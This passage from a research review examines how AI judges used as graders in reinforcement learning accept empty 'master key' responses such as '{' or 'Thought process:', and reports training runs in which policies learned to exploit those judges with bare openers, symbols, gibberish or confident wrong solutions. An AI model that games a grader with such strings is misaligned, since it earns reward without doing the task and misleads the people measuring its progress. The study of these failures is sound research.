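### Two opposite results for Qwen2.5-72B

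The two probes give conflicting results for Qwen2.5-72B. It is among the most easily fooled judges in the first, at 66.8%, and among the safest in the second, at 1.2%. The difference in strings can't fully explain this gap, because both probes include a lone comma. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the comma on 77.3% of MATH problems in the first probe. In the second, it accepted bare symbols, including the comma, on 0.4% of fairly similar competition problems.

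The prompts differ in several ways. The right-hand column describes the prompt that Huang and colleagues used for general judges in their accuracy tests and presumably kept for the probe.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text shown | Question, response, reference answer | Response and reference answer |
| Name for the response | "Solution Process" | "Extracted Answer" |
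| Output | YES or NO at once | Free to reason, then 1 or 0 |
| Instruction on bad responses | Reject if unclear, incomplete or ambiguous | Reject if nonsensical, such as a random string |

Both prompts instruct the judge to reject responses like these, so the instruction is unlikely to be the main cause. Having the judge reason first doesn't look like the cause either. When Zhao and colleagues let Qwen2.5-72B reason and vote, its false positive rate on MATH rose slightly, from 78.7% to 81%.

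The question is a better candidate. Zhao and colleagues also ran their standard prompt without the question, leaving only the response and the reference.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
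| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

On mathematics, this change alone lowers Qwen2.5-72B's rate to about the level Huang and colleagues measured. On MATH, the rate for the comma drops from 77.3% to 1.7%. If their probe did leave out the question, that explains most of the conflict.

Removing the question hardly helped, however, on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions from many fields, where Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the master keys. A third audit, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), also found a judge that accepts empty answers without seeing any question. It copied the no-question prompt from Huang and colleagues and used the same 471 problems. With that prompt, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "{" on 69% of the problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. With the other team's prompt, also without the question, the same model had accepted "Thought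 process:" on only 12.1% of MATH problems.

Reasoning may explain this second gap, since Lyu and colleagues let the judge write up to 1,024 tokens before its verdict. Reasoning and voting had also made Qwen2.5-7B much worse at judging mathematics. If reasoning is the cause, it hurts the 7B model badly and the 72B model much less, at least when neither sees the question. Nobody has tested both models on the same strings with reasoning and without the question.

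Even the two teams that share a prompt don't quite agree. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3% of bare symbols. Their list of patterns shows about six symbols, of which "{" came up most often. If the judge accepted that symbol 69% of the time, the group's average should have been above 11% even if it rejected every other symbol. Some detail of the set-up must differ, such as the exact prompt or the mix of symbols. A small experiment that ran Qwen2.5-72B on the 471 problems with one set of strings, and varied the question and the reasoning separately, would settle much of the disagreement.

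The two studies also disagree about how a judge's size affects its FPR. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models and found that the rate was low at 0.5 billion parameters, high at 1.5 and 3 billion, low at 7 and 14 billion, and high again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model accepted few master keys only because it was useless as a judge (its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.10). In the probe by Huang and colleagues, the average fell from 6.2% at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.2% at 72 billion, with a slight rise at 32 billion. The 32-billion model accepted 16.6% of answer explanations, while the 14- and 72-billion models accepted none. Neither result supports a simple rule that bigger judges are safer or easier to exploit. With the question in the prompt, though, the largest Qwen2.5 models were clearly a poor choice.

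### Why a judge might accept nothing

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the question themselves, compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response, and output YES when the two match. They got the idea from Claude 4, which sometimes did this openly despite its instructions. They rarely saw other models do it. As a partial test, they point to the prompt without the question, which leaves the judge nothing to solve. With that prompt, false positives on mathematics nearly vanished.

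That result fits the self-solving hypothesis but also fits others, and some of the data count against self-solving. Qwen2.5-72B, restricted to a one-word output, accepted "Solution" on 90.9% of AIME problems. To do this by solving them, it would have had to get nine tenths of a hard competition right with no written working, which is implausible unless it had memorised the answers. General-Verifier has only 1.5 billion parameters, and its prompt forbids it to solve the question, yet it accepted "Thought process:" on most AIME problems. Self-solving also does not explain why half of the keys still worked on NaturalReasoning after the question was removed.

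A weaker version of the idea would avoid the first difficulty. The judge may only be checking whether the reference looks like a reasonable answer to the question, which requires no solving but would also stop working without the question. No experiment has separated the two versions. An experiment could give the judge a wrong but plausible reference answer along with a master key. The judge should output NO if it had solved the problem, and still output YES if it was only checking plausibility.

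Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation for judges that reason before giving a verdict. The reasoning is free text, and a strange response can steer it. In one case, the problem is to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, the reference is 0.3 and the response is "{". R1-Distill-Verifier copies 0.3 from the reference and describes the response as a set containing only that number. It then reasons that a set with one number is equivalent to the number itself, and accepts the response. In another case, the response is a long run of random characters. The judge repeats the string in its reasoning, stops, and declares it mathematically equivalent to 2039191.

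These transcripts show how an error can happen, but they don't show that reasoning makes generative judges vulnerable. The main evidence for that is the contrast with xVerify, which differs from the generative judges in training and prompt as well as output format. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that training matters a great deal. Qwen2.5-72B had no room to reason under their standard prompt, and it still accepted two thirds of the master keys. Multi-sub RM also outputs only YES or NO, but it was trained to grade, and it accepted 1.1%, even though Qwen2.5-72B had supplied the labels for its training data. A judge can evidently learn to compare answers from a teacher without picking up the teacher's tendency to accept empty ones, perhaps because the responses in the data were real attempts.

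Huang and colleagues also point to training as part of the explanation. A judge that learns only to separate correct from incorrect answers may learn to ignore irrelevant features of the text, while one that learns to write whole gradings may pick up accidental associations. The pattern across judges is consistent with this. Specialised judges that give a bare verdict (xVerify and Multi-sub RM) had average rates of about 1% or less, while those that write out their reasoning or a report had rates between 8% and 19%. However, this compares only a handful of models that different groups built from different data. A clean test would train two judges on the same examples, one with written reasoning and one without.

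### Newer judges

Lyu and colleagues' audit, published in November 2026, covers 14 strings, one for each of the 13 earlier types plus "Thought process:". It includes two Qwen models released in 2026. The table gives the results for the two most important strings. Accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on correct responses and its accuracy on wrong ones, measured on 1,000 ordinary responses, half of them correct.

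| Judge | Question in prompt | Accuracy | "{" | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Yes | 97.9% | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | 93.3% | 13% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 98.7% | 69% | 86% |
| xVerify-0.5B | Yes | 98.5% | 0.4% or less | 0.4% or less |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | No | Not measured | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | Not measured | 0% | 1.5% |

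Ordinary accuracy is a very weak indicator of a judge's resistance to empty responses. Qwen2.5-7B and xVerify-0.5B have nearly the same accuracy, but one accepts "Thought process:" on six out of seven problems, while the other almost never does.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted essentially one of the 14 strings, an opening bracket, which it accepted on about 400 of the 471 problems. It rejected boasts, false system messages and gibberish. A test with a different symbol might have missed this flaw. The model does better than older judges, but the flaw works on so many problems that it could still matter in training. The audit ran the model with its thinking mode off, so it doesn't show whether the model would have caught the error with longer reasoning. The later model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only "Thought process:" on seven problems and "True" on two.

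Two models are too few to establish a trend. The team was also looking for judges that a policy might be able to exploit, so it required at least one string with a false positive rate of about 10%, which Qwen3.6 had and Qwen3.8 did not. The audit didn't include the strongest closed models of 2026.

Evidence on closed models comes mostly from tests of accuracy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra scored 99.6% with a basic grading prompt and 83.5% with a long one, while GPT-5.5 fell only from 100% to 98%. Those tests didn't use master keys, but they show that prompt wording can still considerably change recent judges' verdicts. A false-positive rate therefore applies to a judge with a particular prompt, and a developer who edits the prompt needs to measure it again.

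A fixed list of strings can also miss the ones that fool a particular judge. Gupta and Joshi summarise an attack by Li and colleagues that searches for such strings among the tokens the judge itself is likely to produce. The tokens it found raised the FPR above 90% for 22 of 24 judge-dataset combinations. These rates are an upper limit, because the search could choose tokens that a policy would hardly ever write. Appending more realistic tokens to a response gave rates of 27.5% to 58% for judges built on Llama and at most 23% for those built on Qwen and Gemma.

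All of these tests gave the judge a reference answer. The survey also describes a judge without one, which rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Convincing wrong solutions would be harder to add to a blocklist than empty responses.

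## Training experiments with errors planted in the grader

A static test counts a grader's errors but doesn't show how they affect a policy during training. To measure this, researchers take a task with a reliable checker, corrupt the checker's verdicts in a known way and train a policy on the corrupted rewards. They then use the uncorrupted verdicts to measure how much the policy has improved. Early experiments of this kind used random errors, and their results suggested that such errors slow training but do little else.

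### Errors that strike at random

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the rewards while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. The model's accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% with clean rewards.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, offer a theory of why training survives so much noise. They describe a grader by a single number, Youden's J:

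J = TPR − FPR

TPR is the true positive rate, the share of correct responses that the grader accepts (one minus the FNR). J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a grader that accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than correct ones. Flipping 40% of a perfect grader's verdicts gives a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, so J is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

The role of J follows from the formula for the advantage in GRPO. A correct response earns an average reward equal to the TPR, and a wrong response earns the FPR. Subtracting the group mean lowers both by the same amount, and dividing by the standard deviation σ rescales both. On average, then, the advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. If p is the share of the policy's responses that are wrong and η is the learning rate, the simplest version of the theory gives

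rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

If J is positive, p falls towards zero and the policy learns the task. If J is negative, p rises towards one and the policy collapses. As long as J is positive, its size affects only how fast the policy learns. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the grader's verdicts, each independently of the others. The table gives the model's accuracy on other problems after two passes through the training set, averaged over five runs.

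| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The untrained policy scored 12.8%, so the sign of J predicted the direction of change correctly. The evidence for "rate, not fate" is weaker, because every noisy run ended below the clean one and the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up.

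The two graders with a J of 0.3 also differed, and the one with only false positives did more damage than the one with only false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to how quickly errors die out late in training, but their late-stage formula favours the grader with only false positives. The early stage explains the difference better, because when most responses are wrong, a high FPR makes σ large, which shrinks the advantage gap. At the policy's starting accuracy, J/σ is about 1.6 for the grader with only false negatives and 0.7 for the one with only false positives.

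In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested what rate of random grading errors starts to hurt training. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection, each with three tests, and evaluated it on 90 others. In the main experiment, they inverted all the test results for randomly chosen groups of responses. Runs without these errors scored 0.890 late in training, where the score is roughly the share of tests passed. Inverting up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about two. At 40%, scores dropped substantially. The uncertainty is larger than the small losses. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

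Inverting a whole group is a mild form of error. It reverses every advantage in the group, so at a 20% rate the average advantage shrinks to 60% of its clean value but keeps the same sign. Real graders usually misjudge some responses in a group and not others. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the grades of single responses at a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.863, and flipping single test results gave 0.852. Inverting 10% of groups gave 0.883, almost the same as clean training. Most of these comparisons use two runs per setting.

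Random errors give the policy nothing to exploit, because every wrong response has the same chance of being accepted. But if a judge accepts "Thought process:" on most questions, the policy can learn to write that phrase to get reward.

### Errors that follow a pattern

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted grader errors that a policy could learn to trigger or avoid. The policies had to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can work out the exact answer, so the researchers always knew which responses were correct. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four responses to each. They set the difficulty so that the policies started at roughly 20% accuracy and reached about 90% after training without planted errors.

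Some of the planted errors were random, for comparison, and the others depended on the response. One grader rejected correct answers that used the LaTeX code for a displayed formula, and another rejected correct answers that didn't. A third rejected every response in English. Other graders accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, or any response containing a particular word. The table, which omits the English rule, gives accuracy on 500 new sums after training.

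| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects answers without a displayed formula | 85.1% | 84.6% |
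| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the truth | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and patterned false negatives caused what Egashira and colleagues call a delay, in which accuracy lags behind clean training but ends at a similar level. With the formatting rules, the policy first dropped the format that the grader rejected and then learned arithmetic as usual. The rule against English also caused only a delay, though a longer one, even though the grader at first rejected nearly every correct answer. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that fooled the language detector. Both still needed the correct answer to earn the reward. However, some OLMo runs did not reach a similar level to clean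 training. When the grader rejected half of its correct answers at random, OLMo finished 13.5 points lower, and only a longer run could show whether it would catch up.

When the grader accepted near misses, accuracy improved and then plateaued. By about step 50, nearly all of the policy's wrong answers were close enough for the grader to accept. Almost every response in a group then received the same reward, so the advantages were zero and training stopped making the policy more exact.

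The word "python" caused Qwen to lose most of its ability to solve the sums. Before training, it solved 86.2% of them at least once in 16 attempts. After training with this grader, it solved 4.0%.

### Why "Certainly" gives a plateau and "python" a collapse

Both words guarantee the reward, which an ordinary attempt initially earns only about one time in five. A response that starts with "Certainly!" then solves the sum step by step, usually correctly, but a response that mentions Python then writes a program. The policy can't run the program, so it makes up the output. In one example, the correct answer was 79.637 and the policy reported −33.054. GRPO reinforces every token of an accepted response, so the policy learned to write programs and invent their results.

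Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage, which they define as the average advantage that responses containing a trigger would have received from a perfect grader. It is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be more accurate than other responses to the same question, and negative if they tend to be less accurate.

To test whether conditional advantage predicts the outcome, the team trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time with a different three-word trigger phrase. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained policy's responses, and about half had a positive conditional advantage. The table shows four of these runs.

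| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage caused plateaus. With "to the result" as the trigger, the policy tended to write "add X to the result" whenever it had to add. This earned the reward even if the answer was wrong, which removed the pressure to improve. "Reason step by" is part of the prompt, and the policy learned to keep repeating the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but did no harm. It was rarer at the start, and it disappeared as the policy learned to answer correctly without it.

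Frequency and conditional advantage therefore both matter, at least for this model and task. Each phrase had only one run. A phrase in 5% of responses is rare only by this experiment's standards, and the master keys in the previous section may be far rarer in a policy's ordinary output.

Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking its answers, and its accuracy on mathematics still peaked above 70%. Conditional advantage also helps to explain this result. Such phrases presumably accompany careful reasoning in this model, so rewarding them encourages reasoning that the model can already do.

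### Why the average error rate fails to predict the outcome

The grader that accepts "python" also accepts every correct answer, so its TPR is 1, its J can never be negative, and under the theory of Rad and colleagues it should not cause a collapse. Their theory assumes that every wrong response has the same chance of being accepted, but this grader accepts a wrong response if and only if it contains the word. Its FPR can also be very low before training, when few responses contain the word. A grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a much higher FPR at that stage, yet OLMo reached 87.4% with it.

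An experiment with near misses supports the same conclusion. Egashira and colleagues started with a grader that accepted wrong answers within a range around the correct one. They then removed half of the range, so the grader accepted only wrong answers that were too high or only those that were too low. This grader made fewer errors than the original, but the policies trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because a policy that can't hit a target exactly does best to aim for the middle of the accepted range, and removing half of the range moved its middle from the correct answer to a wrong one.

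Policies exploit a trigger less when it is less reliable. When "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, neither policy collapsed completely, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policies stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with a clean grader, probably because honest attempts soon succeeded more than half of the time and so earned more reward than the trigger. On tasks that the policy can't learn to solve, it might still exploit a trigger that works half of the time.

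A flaw's effect also depends on the policy, partly because some triggers are hard for a policy to use. A grader that accepted wrong answers of a certain length mostly caused delays, because the policy struggled to hit that length. The exception was a length of around 300, which was close to what the policy wrote anyway. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python" during training, so it learned normally with the grader that had ruined the other two models. But it collapsed with most of the near-miss graders, which had only stalled the others.

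The main patterns held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but they come from one arithmetic task and triggers the researchers chose.

### Cheap judges with natural errors

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, September 2026) seems to support the reassuring view. The team trained policies with ordinary judges and planted no errors. The tasks were medical, legal and financial questions, each with a rubric (a list of weighted criteria for a good answer). The judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted total. The team screened 52 models as judges and chose 12 to use in training. The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained for about 100 steps. Three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then scored the trained policies.

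An inexpensive judge, Gemma 4 26B, worked nearly as well as the best one. Across the three fields, the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with it scored an average of one point below the policy trained with the best judge in each comparison. It achieved 95% of that policy's improvement, and grading cost an estimated 98.8% less than with the expensive models. Using the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy cost even less but left an average gap of 2.7 points. On the full mix of medical questions, that gap was 6.2 points and the policy achieved less than half of the possible improvement. The researchers identified both choices after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance might do worse.

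The study also contains failures that do not show up in the averages. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the expensive models about equally well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 0.76. Training with Gemma as the judge produced one of the best policies, but when Qwen3 8B was both the policy and the judge, the policy ended up worse than before training. This agrees with the results of Egashira and colleagues, since judges with similar average agreement led to opposite outcomes. With a weaker judge, LFM2 24B (F1 of 0.54), the 8-billion-parameter policy still improved on hard medical questions, while the 1.7-billion-parameter policy fell well below its starting score.

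Plesner and colleagues did not test for exploitable biases or work out which errors caused the failures, so the study can't show that training is robust to a judge that a master key can fool. They also did not train a policy with any of the expensive models, so the small gaps are relative to the best judge they tried, which also makes errors. If the expensive models share a bias with the training judge, they would score exploitation of that bias as improvement.

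Using rubrics may also have helped, because they have about a dozen criteria per question and a grading mistake on one criterion usually changes the reward by only a fraction. In the arithmetic experiment, a single mistake turned a reward of 0 into 1. A rubric would give less protection if a phrase made the judge accept every criterion at once.

### Code tests that always accept the same wrong programs

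Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that come from gaps in an existing test suite rather than being planted. MBPP's three or so tests per problem miss some bugs, and a wrong program that passes them will pass every time, so the errors aren't random. Zhang trained five policies with these tests and five with a stricter suite of about 105 tests per problem. All ten runs otherwise used the same setup, training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps on 250 problems. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance.

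The policies trained on the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On new problems scored with the stricter tests, they scored only 0.20 points lower. The upper limit of the estimate was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand.

The policies also did not learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests stayed flat throughout training. Under human-approved rules, 48% of these programs were wrong, and many of the rest failed because of faults in the stricter tests. The models made the same kinds of mistake before training, so the weak tests were rewarding errors that already existed. Zhang then trained two other models for 800 steps and again found no increase in this share, though the check on one of them could have missed a moderate increase.

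The small gap offers limited reassurance, because training with either set of tests raised accuracy on new problems by only about two points on average. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. In the arithmetic experiment, clean training added 65 points or more, so errors in the grader could reduce the gain by much more.

### What could reconcile the studies

Training length can't explain the whole difference between Zhang's result and the arithmetic experiment, because the near-miss errors had become dominant by step 50, while Zhang saw no growth in 800 steps. Longer runs could still matter for triggers that a policy rarely writes.

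A better explanation is that the errors in Zhang's tests are specific to individual problems, so rewarding them doesn't reinforce a single habit. The problem with the most truly wrong programs had 55, and no two were the same. "Python", by contrast, worked on every sum, much as a master key works on many questions.

Errors in individual tasks can still do harm. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the reference answers to some questions with the policy's most common wrong answer. Qwen models improved on new questions even when almost all the references were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards but did worse on new questions, which suggests that they learned the wrong answers. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also links tolerance of bad rewards to how well a model can already do the task. Qwen2.5-7B tolerated them well in mathematics,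 where it was already strong. The 40% noise result of Lv and colleagues comes from the same model and subject, so it may not apply to a model learning something new.

The effect of model size is mostly unknown. Zhang's policies had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest policy in any of these studies had 32 billion, which is small by current standards. A stronger policy solves more tasks correctly, so it can gain less reward from a trigger, but it may also find triggers that a small one would never write.

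None of these studies isolated the effect of tasks sharing a flaw. An experiment could do this by comparing two graders that have the same false positive rate before training, one that accepts the same phrase on every task and one that accepts a different wrong answer on each. If sharing is what matters, the false positive rate should climb towards 1 with the first grader and stay roughly flat with the second.

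## Training runs in which policies exploited real judges

Ordinary judges can share an error of this kind even if no one planted it. Zhao and colleagues discovered this by accident when one of their training runs failed, which led them to test master keys.

### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao and colleagues report a run that trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions collected from the web, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The policy wrote four responses to each question, and the judge compared each one with a reference answer. Early in training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and stayed that short. The policy wrote openers such as "Solution" and then stopped, and the judge kept accepting them.

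After training, the team gave the policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Eleven variations on these openers made up most of the rest. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

Any of these openers could be the first line of a real solution, so the policy probably only had to learn to stop there. Training included a small penalty for drifting from the original model, but this didn't prevent the collapse.

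Zhao and colleagues plot a healthy run beside the collapsed one without explaining how the two differed, so their result can't show how likely such a collapse is. Gupta and Joshi summarise a better test by Li and colleagues, who repeated a run on MATH problems with ten random seeds and a judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict. Five of the ten runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses. The outcome therefore depends heavily on chance, and a single healthy run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

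### Rules first, then a judge

Huang and colleagues had good reason to use a judge, since Math-Verify was rejecting correct answers. Their DeepScaleR run with Math-Verify as the only grader raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six math benchmarks from 41.0 to 55.0.

They then added a judge for the responses that Math-Verify rejects, a design they call a hybrid verifier. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had no special training in grading. With the hybrid verifier, the average score rose to 57.3 and training took 25.7% longer.

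The judge would have been a poor grader alone, because small models sometimes overthink easy comparisons. In a static test on DeepScaleR questions, it recognised only 77% of correct answers. Math-Verify recognised 93.5%, and the two together recognised 96.8%, though precision fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.6%.

The gain of 2.3 points is somewhat uncertain because it is the difference between the best checkpoints of two runs, and more than a third of it comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. But the team also found gains on two other training sets, with General-Verifier as the judge. The table gives the best score from each run. The first two rows are averages over the six mathematical benchmarks, and the last is the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

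| Training questions | Before training | Rules only | Rules, then General-Verifier | Rules, then R1-Distill-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| General science | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

### A more accurate judge that the policy exploited

R1-Distill-Verifier, the fine-tuned version of the same judge, was more accurate on ordinary responses, so the team expected it to work better in training.

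Huang and colleagues again compared the rewards with the verdicts of a gold checker, GPT-4o, which is more trusted and plays no part in training. On DeepScaleR, the two stayed close for about 450 steps, or roughly 3.7 million responses. The reward then surged, and towards the end both the score from GPT-4o and accuracy on the benchmarks fell steeply. The policy had learned to write either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long run of gibberish. The table's score of 55.6 does not reflect this collapse because it comes from the best checkpoint.

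Putting rules first gave no protection, because Math-Verify rejected "{" and the hybrid verifier then passed it to the judge.

The same thing happened on the other training sets. On Skywork-OR1, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts at step 400, and the best policy scored 3.2 points lower than with rules alone. On general science, the gap appeared after about 200 steps and reached roughly 0.2, on a scale where 1 means every response earns the reward. The policy's best GPQA score was slightly below its score before training.

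Policies don't always exploit a judge that accepts empty strings. The original judge had accepted bare symbols 23.6% of the time in the static test, against 29.5% for the fine-tuned version, yet the policy didn't exploit it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak, and the next section examines a more specific explanation. When Lyu and colleagues trained a smaller policy against both judges on hard problems, it exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three. Huang and colleagues also report no exploitation of xVerify, whose run is discussed with the tests of repairs, or of General-Verifier, although it had accepted gibberish 18% of the time.

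### Judges without a reference answer

The judges in all of the earlier runs could see the correct answer, but Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, withheld it. The judge saw a GSM8K problem and a proposed solution, and had to say whether the final answer was correct. The reward was a calibrated measure of how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, in 12 pairings with eight judges. Each pairing had two to four runs of 150 to 250 steps, with 64 responses per step. Before training, Wang set a threshold for each pairing so that the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers, and used that threshold to count acceptances from then on.

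The table shows how often the policy answered 200 held-out problems correctly and how often the judge accepted its answers, before training and at step 150. AUC, a measure of the judge's quality, is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column, depth, is explained below.

| Policy | Judge | AUC | Accuracy | Acceptance | Depth |
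|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.975 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.989 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.834 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.853 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.673 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.816 |
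| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.374 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.677 | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.965 |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.697 | 0.61 → 0.44 | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.802 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.702 | 0.61 → 0.47 | Not recorded | 0.980 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.808 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.654 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.414 |

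Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. No pairing's mean accuracy across runs ever rose by more than 0.04.

A developer who looked only at the training responses could have missed this, because their accuracy rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairings. In training, a policy samples its responses with some randomness, but Wang measured held-out accuracy with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. In the four rising pairings that Wang checked at step 50, the sampled responses had mostly moved closer to the greedy ones. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.23 with sampling but by only 0.035 with greedy decoding, and the smaller increase could be noise.

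Wang also repeated the training with gold rewards, given only when the final number was right. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 0.054 in greedy accuracy (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), an improvement that training against judges had prevented. The smaller policy gained 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, so the short training recipe may explain its lack of progress. The recipe does not explain its losses, because the policy finished at 0.32 with gold rewards and at 0.02 with the weakest OLMo judge.

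The policies learned to write out solutions rather than submit empty strings. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly calculated that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the best in the study, gave this solution a score of 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

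In a sample of 220 accepted answers, 127 set up the problem wrongly, 54 made an arithmetic error and 28 misread a quantity. Nearly all were written fluently and confidently.

### Whether the judge or the gap sets the pace

Some of these judges gave way much faster and further than others. To compare them, Wang measured depth, the share of the remaining room for false positives that the policy had filled:

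depth = (FPR − initial FPR) / (1 − initial FPR)

For the smaller policy and the best judge, the false positive rate rose from 0.16 to about 0.47, which is about 37% of the largest possible increase. The table gives the average depth over steps 101 to 150.

Judges with higher AUC tended to be exploited less deeply. The rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The interval should be wider, because it treats the 12 pairings as independent even though they share judges and policies. Within each model family, the larger judge also did better, but size was a poor predictor across families. With the smaller policy, the depth was 0.37 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 0.85 for the OLMo judge of the same size.

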